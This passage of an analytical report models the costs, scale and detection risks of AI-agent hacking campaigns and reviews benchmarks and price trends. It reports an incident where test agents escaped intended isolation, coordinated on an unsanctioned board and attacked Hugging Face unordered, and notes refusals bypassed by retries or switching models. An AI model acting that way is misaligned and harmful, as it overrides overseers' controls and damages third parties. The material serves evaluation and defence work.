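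The command rate gives a rough idea of how many agents were running at once. In the step-time example in the previous section, an agent issued a command every 42 seconds, or 86 an hour, so 1,500 an hour would take about 17 agents. At ten seconds per command, it would take about four. By the same reasoning, the Mexican campaign doesn't look highly parallel. One person typing 40 commands an hour could enter its 5,000 or more AI-executed commands in about 125 hours, which fits into seven weeks. The AI may have helped more by supplying skill and thinking than by saving typing.

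In a third ARTEX campaign, the agents pursued cryptocurrency. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that they sent 400,791 messages while working on 292 objectives and produced 230 findings. Spider's Web reports that the campaign lasted four days, so the agents sent more than one message a second on average. If each agent took 42 seconds per message, about 49 agents would have had to work at once.

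The agents found real vulnerabilities and got into databases, but the attacker earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful reply from a payment system for a successful theft. The campaign's throughput was high if measured by findings, but no thefts succeeded.

### 700 agents on one target

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the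 attack, which lasted several days.

NorForge's operator had perhaps 45 attempts spread over 1,200 targets, whereas here 700 agents worked on one target. The agents were contributing to a joint attack, so the throughput formula counts the whole group as a single attempt, and dividing one compromise by 700 to get a 0.14% success rate would be meaningless. Nobody chose the number 700 to suit the task, so it doesn't show how many agents such an attack needs.

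Sharing also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. If one agent posts a password that works, the others can skip that step, and if one posts a false finding, hundreds may waste time on it. Reading the board also uses tokens. If each of the 70,000 items were 200 tokens long and all 1,200 agents read every item once, each agent would read 14 million tokens and the group would read 16.8 billion. Twice as many agents, each posting at the same rate, would read four times as much, so a large group has to summarise its findings or divide into teams. Dividing agents into planners and workers, as ARTEX does, is one way to do this.

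### What limits the number of targets

**The operator's attention.** The campaign against shops made about 48 new attempts a day. An operator working eight hours a day could give each attempt ten minutes at most, so the campaign was possible only because the agents needed very little direction. The ARTEX operators whose records Check Point examined mostly asked for progress updates and occasionally changed priorities. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in more often, for example to give the agents a 2022 export from a Greek government mail server whose authentication keys still worked.

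In August 2025, Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, predicted this shift in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, saying that groups of autonomous agents would remove "human attention bottlenecks" and leave operators with high-level control. NorForge's Fagerland considers his find proof that agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. But in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team says there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop. Both statements can be true if Nambiar counts choosing the targets and the goal as part of the loop.

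Attacks can also fail because of work the operator skips. Spending 15 minutes checking each of the 230 findings would have taken the cryptocurrency thief more than 57 hours, or seven working days, and the campaign lasted four days. Without those checks, nobody corrected the agents that wrongly concluded a theft had worked.

**Accounts and computing.** If 45 agents each send a 100,000-token conversation every 42 seconds, together they send 6.4 million tokens a minute. AI providers limit how much an account can send, so an attacker at this scale needs a high limit, several accounts or stolen keys. Heavy use is also easier to notice. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reports that traffic to and from Claude Code gave the first sign of GTG-1002's attack, and that the attack was visible only in aggregate. Splitting the work among many accounts or providers makes the overall pattern harder to see.

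Attackers can also avoid the strictest providers. Among the ten ARTEX installations that Check Point examined, safeguards stopped only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Neither of the two model families in Unit 42's Cairn case refused anything. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own hardware. Self-hosting would remove the provider's limits and the chance that the provider notices the attack, but the attacker could run only as many agents as the hardware allows.

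The number of vulnerable systems limits how much an attacker gains by running more agents. If each attempt takes L hours and C agents run at once, attacking N targets takes about N × L / C hours, but never less than L. With 23-hour attempts, 45 agents would take about 26 days to attack 1,200 websites, and 1,200 agents would take 23 hours. Using 10,000 agents would still take 23 hours unless the extra agents could help on sites that others were already attacking. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's first scan found only 462 possible targets, so the attacker would soon have run out even if every attack had succeeded.

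Other attackers target the same vulnerable sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that the internet scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet. About 650 of them are in two blocks of identical machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations. Some may belong to legitimate testers. If even 100 of these belonged to criminals who each attacked 1,200 sites, many would be attacking the same ones, and a site would be worth less to later attackers if an earlier one had already emptied it or its owner had fixed the flaw.

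**Outcomes with a common cause.** In Unit 42's Cairn case, the attackers used the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro to retry targets that had resisted V4 Flash, which suggests they understood that repeated failures can share a cause.

Successes can also share a cause. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes agents that Amazon observed attacking East Asian universities. The agents spent about 16 hours on one server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, without success. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and went from studying the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Amazon believes the attacker used the same flaw to get into a second university. If so, the second break-in was not an independent success, and a single fix would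 have stopped both.

When attacks on many targets succeed or fail for a common reason, the average number of victims stays the same but the actual number is much harder to predict. If each of 200 targets has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the attacker compromises 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If all 200 run the same program and the agents have a 10% chance of finding a flaw in it, the average is still 20, but the attacker has a 90% chance of compromising none and a 10% chance of compromising all 200.

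### How a test could measure it

The tests described in earlier sections mostly score one attempt on one target. Evaluators may run ten attempts on a cyber range in parallel to save time, but they report how many succeeded, and running the attempts one after another would give the same result. The ARTEMIS trial comes closer to measuring parallel attacks, because up to eight agents worked at once on a university network of about 8,000 machines, but the researchers didn't vary the number of agents. Wiz Research and Irregular had agents choose among ten websites, which tests how well they divide their attention but not how many sites they can attack in parallel.

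A test of parallel operation would need a large set of simulated organisations, perhaps 200. Some should have no usable flaw and several should share one, so that the evaluator can distinguish many separate successes from one success repeated. The same model and harness would then attack the whole set with one, ten and 100 agents. The main result would be the parallel efficiency:

efficiency = throughput with C agents / (C × throughput with one agent)

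If one agent compromises 0.1 targets a day and 100 agents compromise six, the efficiency is 60%. Comparing runs with and without a shared board would show whether sharing helps.

The evaluator would also record how many minutes a person spent directing the agents, because an efficiency of 100% means little if it takes ten operators to reach it. It would also be useful to record the peak number of tokens per minute, which determines how many accounts an attacker would need, and the number of successes that agents claimed but didn't achieve. The evaluator should record the time and level of access for each compromise, so that nobody has to choose later between the figures of nine and 140.

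Cost may explain why such tests are scarce. At $5 per target, as in the attacks on shops, one attempt on each of 200 organisations would cost about $1,000. At the $85 AISI paid for a long range attempt, the same test would cost $17,000, or $51,000 if run at three levels of concurrency. These figures exclude the cost of building the 200 organisations.

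## When a failed attempt has a price

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate assumes that a failed attempt wastes only tokens. On a live network, a failure may also alert defenders, who then block the attacker, change a stolen password or fix the flaw. Irregular therefore limits its measure to attackers who try many targets, and excludes operations against a single, closely watched target. Adding the chance of being shut out to the formula gives different results for the two kinds of attacker.

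### Getting in before the path closes

Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p. With probability d it fails and closes the path, so that the attacker can never try that target again. Otherwise it fails and nothing changes. Let W be the chance that an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets in. Then

W = p + (1 − p − d) × W

which gives

W = p / (p + d)

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt is certain to get in eventually if the path never closes. If each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of closing the path, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 50%. If that chance of closure is 10%, overall success falls to about 9%. In the last case, a bigger budget doesn't help because the attacker makes only about nine attempts on average before getting in or being shut out.

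An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can move on to another one after being shut out. Each target then costs c / (p + d) on average, where c is the cost of an attempt, and a share p / (p + d) of the targets fall. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a cost per success of c / p, the same as before. The chance of being shut out cancels because the attempts are independent, so after a failure the next attempt is as likely to succeed on a new target as on the old one.

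That changes if each closed path costs the attacker B, such as the price of a new server or AI account. There are d / p closed paths for every success, so the cost per success becomes (c + dB) / p. The next table uses p = 1% and attempts that cost $1.

| Chance that an attempt closes the path | Chance of ever breaking into one chosen target | Cost per success, any target, B = $0 | B = $10 | B = $1,000 |
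|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 91% | $100 | $101 | $200 |
| 1% | 50% | $100 | $110 | $1,100 |
| 10% | 9% | $100 | $200 | $10,100 |

Detection therefore matters most to an attacker who wants one particular victim. It matters much less to one who will take any victim, unless being caught means losing more than that one victim. For example, it could expose an exploit for an unpublished flaw, and the attacker could then lose the use of it everywhere.

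New targets can also cost money. The earlier estimate of about $1,500 for taking over a company assumed that a single $1,000 foothold allowed unlimited retries. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, only one foothold in four would lead to a takeover. The attacker would need four footholds on average, which would cost $4,000 and raise the total to about $4,500.

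An attacker can also run out of targets. With a list of 462, like the PaperCut attacker's, an attacker with p = 1% and d = 10% would break into about 42 before running out, although each success would still cost c / p.

If an attack takes A hours on average, defenders take D hours on average to notice and respond, and each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment, the attacker finishes first with probability D / (A + D). If defenders average 24 hours, an attack that averages six hours succeeds 80% of the time, and one that averages 23 hours succeeds 51% of the time. Greater speed helps an agent only if defenders are slow to react. If an automatic system reacts to particular actions, performing them faster makes no difference.

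The model also assumes that being shut out of one target has no effect on the others. But a security company that recognises an attack at one customer can block it at all of them, so even an attacker with many targets could lose hundreds at once.

### StealthBench

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) try to measure how much more a success costs when it has to be discreet. They collected 11 incidents in which security-testing agents found real flaws but behaved in ways a careful professional would avoid, such as deleting live data to prove that they could. They used these incidents to build 14 tasks, each with a small vulnerable web application and a flag. Eight models produced 771 usable runs in total.

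Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) judge each run. Each judge reads the full record of the agent's actions and a rubric for the task, then decides whether the agent gave itself away or did something reckless. A run is a "safe" success if the agent retrieved the flag and at least two judges passed the run. The cost per safe success is the cost of all a model's runs divided by its number of safe successes.

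The last column below is an addition to Dawson and Wood's figures. It assumes that each solved run the judges failed costs the attacker $10, which corresponds to B in the retry model.

| Model | Cost per run | Cost per success | Cost per safe success | With $10 per reckless success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $0.27 | $0.31 | $0.54 | $7.70 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.29 | $0.32 | $0.55 | $8.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | $0.25 | $0.38 | $0.60 | $6.47 |
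| Nemotron 3 Ultra | $0.28 | $0.60 | $0.71 | $2.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.31 | $0.53 | $0.87 | $7.27 |
| Trinity Large | $0.31 | $0.76 | $0.90 | $2.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.58 | $0.72 | $1.08 | $6.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.71 | $1.12 | $2.05 | $10.38 |

Agents solved 68% of all runs, and the judges passed 64% of those solutions. Requiring a safe success raised the cost by a factor of 1.2 (Trinity and Nemotron) to 1.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The increases are small because the measure gives a reckless success no value but adds no cost for it. Once a reckless success costs the attacker more than about 32 cents, Nemotron becomes cheaper than GLM 5.2. At $10, the two models that solved the smallest share of their runs are the cheapest. The column still understates the cost, since an unsolved run can also alert a defender.

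Dawson and Wood had to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to make the model work with their tools, so its $2.05 figure is a poor guide to what it can do.

The comparison between models is also less reliable than it looks. Dawson and Wood repeated runs to replace those lost to provider errors, and some models ended up with more runs on the tasks where safe successes are common. They argue that unequal run counts don't bias the comparison, but this holds only if each model's runs are spread over the tasks in the same way. Opus 4.8 had 10 runs on most of the tasks it usually passed and as few as five on some it never passed. Weighting every task equally lowers its safe success rate from 53.8% to 45%. Nemotron had five runs on each task, so its rate stays at 40%, and the gap between them shrinks from about 14 points to five.

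The rate of safe success also varied widely by task. On one of the 14 tasks, every run by every model was a safe success, while on four others no model achieved one. On one of those four, agents retrieved the flag in 70% of runs, but the judges failed all of those solutions.

The three judges all agreed on 87.9% of the runs. That shows the rubrics produce consistent verdicts, but no human expert checked whether the verdicts were right. All three judges were among the models tested, so they may miss the same things as the agents they assessed. Some of the rubrics also penalise harm more than visibility, though a criminal might not mind deleting a stranger's account if nobody reacted in time.

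StealthBench gives no estimate of d because it doesn't include a detection system or anyone who responds to alerts. A run that the judges failed might go unnoticed on a real network, and one they passed might set off an alarm. The agents' instructions also didn't mention detection, so the figures describe how the models behave by default.

### What the monitoring noticed at AISI

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* comes closer, because the agents worked in an environment with real monitoring. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which had the same defences as the live system but no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

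One model found a previously unknown five-step route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

This was one exercise on one platform, and AISI names neither product, so the result doesn't establish how often commercial monitoring misses agents. It does show that d can differ greatly between two systems monitoring the same activity. With only the basic system, d would have been close to zero in this exercise, and an attacker could have retried almost as freely as on a test range. With the advanced system, d would have depended on whether someone acted on the alerts before the agent finished, which AISI doesn't report.

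### Tests with active defenders

A few 2026 experiments have put a defender on the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks, first without defenders and then with other AI agents defending them. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others for CYBER RANGES, which runs commercial cyber exercises.

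On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture as many flags as it could:

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The larger network had ten nearly identical web servers. Protecting one barely helped, since the attacker could use the other nine. Inside a single network, this attacker was in the same position as one who will accept any victim. The single defender did slow the attacker, which took between 23 and 51 minutes to capture its first flag, depending on the defender's model and position, compared with 22 minutes without a defence.

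An hour of defence by an agent cost $1.31 to $6.41 in tokens for the central version, but the zeros in the last two rows don't show that it would protect a real company. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A shop that did this to its website would shut out its customers as well as the intruder. The results also appear to come from a single session per configuration.

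On a third network, a simulated company, the defender had a 30-minute head start. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker progressed three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines. With a smaller model defending, the attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out.

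Defenders also have to weigh the damage their own response does. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) scores defending agents on both the harm from the attack and the cost of the machines they disable. The agent that limited the attack best also had the highest defence costs. The agent with the best overall score disabled fewer machines, and human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts. A company could raise d by shutting machines down at every suspicion, but it would lose the use of working machines each time the suspicion was wrong.

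### What an undefended range does to the price

Most published costs per success come from test networks with no defenders, such as "The Last Ones". The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences. According to NeuralTrust, which sells security products, AISI's published tests of Claude Opus 5, a later model, still used test networks without active defences.

On such a range d is zero by design, so the measured price is c / p. That formula would be right for an attacker with many similar targets and little to lose if p were the same on a defended network. But p is probably lower there, because defences also stop attempts that would otherwise succeed.

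*CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures this effect for one stage of an attack, when an intruder who has already broken in tries to keep access. On the same 128 tasks, switching on built-in security controls lowered the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Each agent's success rate therefore fell by a factor of at least 2 and at most 6.4. If the attempts cost the same, the cost per success rose by the same factor, even though nobody was watching the network or responding.

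Long attacks are more likely to be caught, because each step carries a risk of detection. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of getting the intruder thrown out. Only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through all 32 steps, and the newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. At the $425 per attempt estimated earlier, the cost per completed network would rise from about $710 to at most $3,700. The actual cost would be somewhat lower, since an agent that is thrown out early stops using tokens, but each new attempt after an ejection would need access to another network.

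There may be no price for a successful attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that Sol and Terra, two models in that family, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. Irregular also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets. Neither finding provides an estimate of d, because "hardened" means difficult to break into, whether or not anyone is watching.

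Evaluators could start to estimate d without building a live defence. They could install ordinary monitoring on an existing range, let every run finish, and record when the first alert appeared. Comparing the share of runs that succeed before the first alert with the overall success rate would show how much of a model's measured performance depends on nobody responding.

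## Projecting the price of a fixed capability

Each cost given so far is for a particular model and date, so forecasting a cost requires deciding what stays the same over time. A fixed capability is a set of tasks completed at a stated success rate. Its price on any date is the lowest expected cost per success among the models then available. The price of the frontier is the cost of running the best model at the time, and it can rise while the price of every fixed capability falls.

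On AISI's range "The Last Ones", for example, a full attempt by Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost about $85. A full attempt by Mythos Preview, announced two months later, probably cost about $425. The best model had become five times as expensive to run, but Mythos Preview could finish the range and Opus 4.6 couldn't. The price of a fixed capability would be the cost, at each later date, of getting as far as Opus 4.6 did, which was 16 steps on average.

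People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different prices. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so running them stays expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Ord could be right about the cost of frontier models even if that is true.

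### Two factors

The cost per success splits into two factors:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per success

The price per token is an average over the mix of cached input, new input and output. Tokens per success includes the tokens spent on failures. If the price per token halves in a year and a newer model uses a fifth as many tokens per success, the cost per success falls by a factor of ten.

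The price per token can also rise while the number of tokens needed falls. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's work, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Tokens per correct answer fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 25 a year. But if GPT-5.2's tokens had each cost three times as much as o4-mini's, the cost per correct answer would have fallen by a factor of only 2.9, or about five a year.

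### How fast prices have fallen outside cybersecurity

Epoch AI took six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, maths and coding, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score. It kept a model only if it was cheaper than every earlier model that had reached the score, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the series starts with GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and ends with Phi 4 at $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 per year, while the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27.

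Across all benchmarks and scores, the price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI used only data since January 2024, the median rose to 200. Epoch AI dates the price falls in the study to between April 2023 and March 2025, so they don't directly measure price changes in 2026.

A series built this way can never rise, because a more expensive model doesn't enter it. The study also compares prices per token and leaves out reasoning models, which write far more tokens than other models. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines, though where the two differed most, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the full cost by a factor of 200. It also warns that some developers may have trained models on benchmark questions, so a cheap model can match an older one's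 score without matching its ability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, which captures both factors. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5 to 10 times a year:

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
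| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

SWE-bench Verified is the most relevant of the three to hacking, because an agent works through real code in many steps, but it also has the weakest evidence. Its interval starts at 0.7, so the cost may have risen.

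Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much.

They also estimate where the savings came from. Better algorithms account for roughly a factor of three a year and cheaper hardware for about 1.4. They attribute much of the rest to competition, which forced companies to accept lower profit margins. Companies can't keep cutting their margins indefinitely, so those savings can run out.

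Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. This newer estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculates how posted prices changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices for models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

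Zhu's rate of price decline depends heavily on the window. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall, and starting the window one month later lowers the rate to about 35% a year. Prices did not measurably fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper ran to August 2026 and gave a rate of 52%, but Zhu had taken the August prices from a different source and has since excluded that month. Zhu also withdrew an earlier result for the price per completed task, because the paper had applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to all earlier months.

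*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier instead of capability. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. These trends track the price of the current model in each tier, but a buyer who needs only last year's flagship capability can get it in a cheaper tier.

| Source | What stays fixed | Price measured | Annual fall |
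|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 data | benchmark score | per token | 50 times (median) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | level of performance | per task | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score | per benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |
| Du, economy tier | market tier | per token | 1.9 times |
| Zhu | estimated capability | per token | 1.7 times |

The estimates differ partly because of timing, since the study with the fastest falls has the oldest data. They also differ because some of the capabilities were newer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. When a model first reaches a level of performance, it has no competitors and is usually expensive, so the first competing models bring the price down quickly. Once many cheap models can do the same thing, the price has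 less room to fall. Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels that several models had already reached in January 2025, and found that the price fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year.

Anyone forecasting the price of a hacking capability therefore needs to specify whether it is new or already widely available. They also need evidence from hacking tasks, and there is little of it.

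### Open models on AISI's tasks

In July 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models with closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at "The Last Ones".

On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best model of its time. AISI concludes that open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the range results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

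AISI then compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved in every attempt. This keeps the tasks and the success rate constant, as pricing a fixed capability requires. The last three rows of the table are calculated from AISI's figures.

| | Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 4 months | 5 months |
| Cost per task | $15.17 and $6.12 | $12.50 and $0.28 |
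| Cost of a range run of 100 million tokens | $85 and $46 | $85 and $1.19 |
| Fall in cost per task | 2.5 times | 45 times |
| Fall in price per token on the range | 1.8 times | 71 times |
| Tokens per task, newer model | about 25% fewer | about 60% more |

GLM-5.2's tokens were cheaper, and it probably needed fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro apparently used more tokens than Opus 4.5, but its lower price per token far outweighed that. These token estimates assume that the mix of token types was the same on the range as on the short tasks, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

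The dollar amounts may cover more than one attempt. At the range's average price, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 with an Opus model, so $15.17 looks like the cost of all five attempts or of attempts with a larger limit. If the amounts cover five attempts, each success cost about $3.03 with Opus 4.6 and $1.22 with GLM-5.2. The ratio between the two models' costs is the same in either case.

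Extending these falls to a full year gives a 15-fold price drop for the first pair and a drop of about 9,100-fold for the second. The second rate is implausible as a forecast, which shows why a single pair of models can't establish a trend. Opus 4.5 was a premium model, and the tasks it solved every time were probably among the easier ones. A cheaper model available in November 2025 might have solved some of them too. If so, part of the 45-fold gap was a difference between expensive and cheap models that existed before DeepSeek V4-Pro came out. A price series should start from the cheapest model that could do the tasks in November 2025.

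The comparison also leaves out the tasks that the open model couldn't solve reliably. DeepSeek V4-Pro's range run cost $1.19 and Opus 4.5's cost $85, but DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, so these costs don't show how much the price of the same capability fell.

### One V8 flaw at three dates

Xint, which sells automated security testing, has published the only price series that follows a single hacking task over several months. Its paper *The falling cost of a hack* describes how seven generally available models searched for a critical zero-day in Chrome's V8 that was not in their training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another search found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

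The cost fell from $43 to $4.24 in two months, a factor of about ten. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about a million in a year, which nobody should expect. The $350 was spent on a search that failed, and a success at that time could have cost $400 or $40,000. Xint's summary also dates the failure to May in one passage and to "eight months ago" in another, so the period these figures cover is uncertain.

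Xint's summary does not give the number of runs. If the $4.24 comes from one successful run, the true success rate could be as low as 2.5% (the lower end of the exact 95% interval). At that rate, finding the flaw would cost about $170 on average, four times the July figure. Showing that the price fell between July and September would require several runs at each date.

Even with more runs, one flaw would be a single data point. If success on a single task rises as steeply with better models as Jorgensen and colleagues found it does with larger token budgets, the price of finding one flaw can collapse within a few months of models first being able to find it, while the average over many flaws falls more slowly. A company choosing a flaw to write about also has a reason to pick one whose price fell dramatically. Finding a flaw is also cheaper than exploiting it. On ExploitBench, a working V8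 exploit cost over $1,500 for each flaw taken to the top tier.

### From $50 to $10, $5 or $1

If a price P falls by a factor of r every year, after t years it is

P(t) = P / r^t

The table applies this to NorForge's estimate of $50 in tokens per website break-in, with the kinds of website, level of access and success rate held constant.

| Annual fall | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
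|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu's rate) | $39 | $30 | $18 |
| 5 times | $22 | $10 | $2 |
| 10 times | $16 | $5 | $0.50 |
| 50 times | $7 | $1 | $0.02 |

After one year, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 30, and after two years by a factor of 900. The starting price is uncertain too, because Fagerland only inferred which model the campaign used.

The slower rates probably suit this case better. The operator seems to have already used a cheap Chinese model, so the first and largest price cuts may be in the past. But the agents took 23 hours for a typical break-in, and better models might need far fewer tokens for the same work, so its cost could plausibly fall fivefold in a year. A fiftyfold fall would require a very large drop in token use or a token price near zero.

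The full cost of a break-in would fall much less than token prices. The invented budget in the section on successful intrusions came to $138 per break-in, with $50 for tokens and $88 for the operator's time, servers and other items. With the $88 unchanged, the total after a year would be $98, $93 or $89 if token prices fell by a factor of 5, 10 or 50. A tenfold fall would cut the total by only a third, and further falls would save little more unless agents also took over the operator's work.

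### How the forecast could go wrong

The forecast uses list prices, which Zhu cautions can be far from the cost of running a model because of subsidies and competitive strategy. DeepSeek V4-Pro's price works out at about 1.2 cents per million tokens on AISI's range. If that is a temporary discount, a forecast based on it starts too low. AISI calculated its open-model costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other providers, so it notes that real computing costs may vary.

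Hardware shortages can also stop prices from falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* includes a November estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The price per token will depend partly on whether demand or supply grows faster.

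The forecast of $5 per successful break-in after a tenfold fall in the cost of each attempt assumes that the attacker still breaks into about 8% of targets. If website owners fix the easiest flaws and the success rate drops to 2%, each success would take four times as many attempts, raising its price to about $21.

The price of breaking into a target can't be projected until a model has succeeded at it. The general evidence suggests that the price could then fall unusually fast. Tracking only tasks that already have a price would therefore miss those that models are about to complete for the first time.

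**Access to strong models.** A model's price matters to an attacker only if the model does what the attacker asks. Developers of closed models can monitor use, block requests and ban accounts. According to AISI, developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's weights, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusals.

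An attacker whom closed providers turn away can't get a new capability until an open model reaches it, and then it may be cheap from the first day instead of falling gradually in price. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is the best available estimate of the delay, but AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 has since finished "The Last Ones", which suggests the delay for that capability was about four months, but it finished less often than Mythos Preview, so the delay at the same reliability is longer.

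The average cost of a break-in can rise while the price of a fixed capability falls, because attackers may use better models on targets that were previously out of reach. Suppose each of an operator's break-ins costs $50 this year. Next year the same sites cost $5 each, but half the operator's break-ins are at better-protected companies that cost $200 each. The average rises to about $103. A campaign's average cost therefore can't confirm or refute the forecast unless investigators know what kind of targets it hit.

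Cost per token can be a poor guide to how much a fixed budget buys. Redwood Research fixes the budget instead of the task. It estimates the longest task that a model has more than a 50% chance of completing for a set fraction of what a human would cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. That length kept doubling about every three months even on tight budgets, so progress was not limited to people willing to pay frontier prices.

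### What evaluators should publish

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish price and resource data with their scores, and Zhu concludes that token counts have to come from repeated measurements, month by month. For hacking tests, a checkable forecast would need:

- a private set of tasks that stays the same from one test to the next, with the success rate required on each task
- the number of attempts, the token limit and the version of the harness
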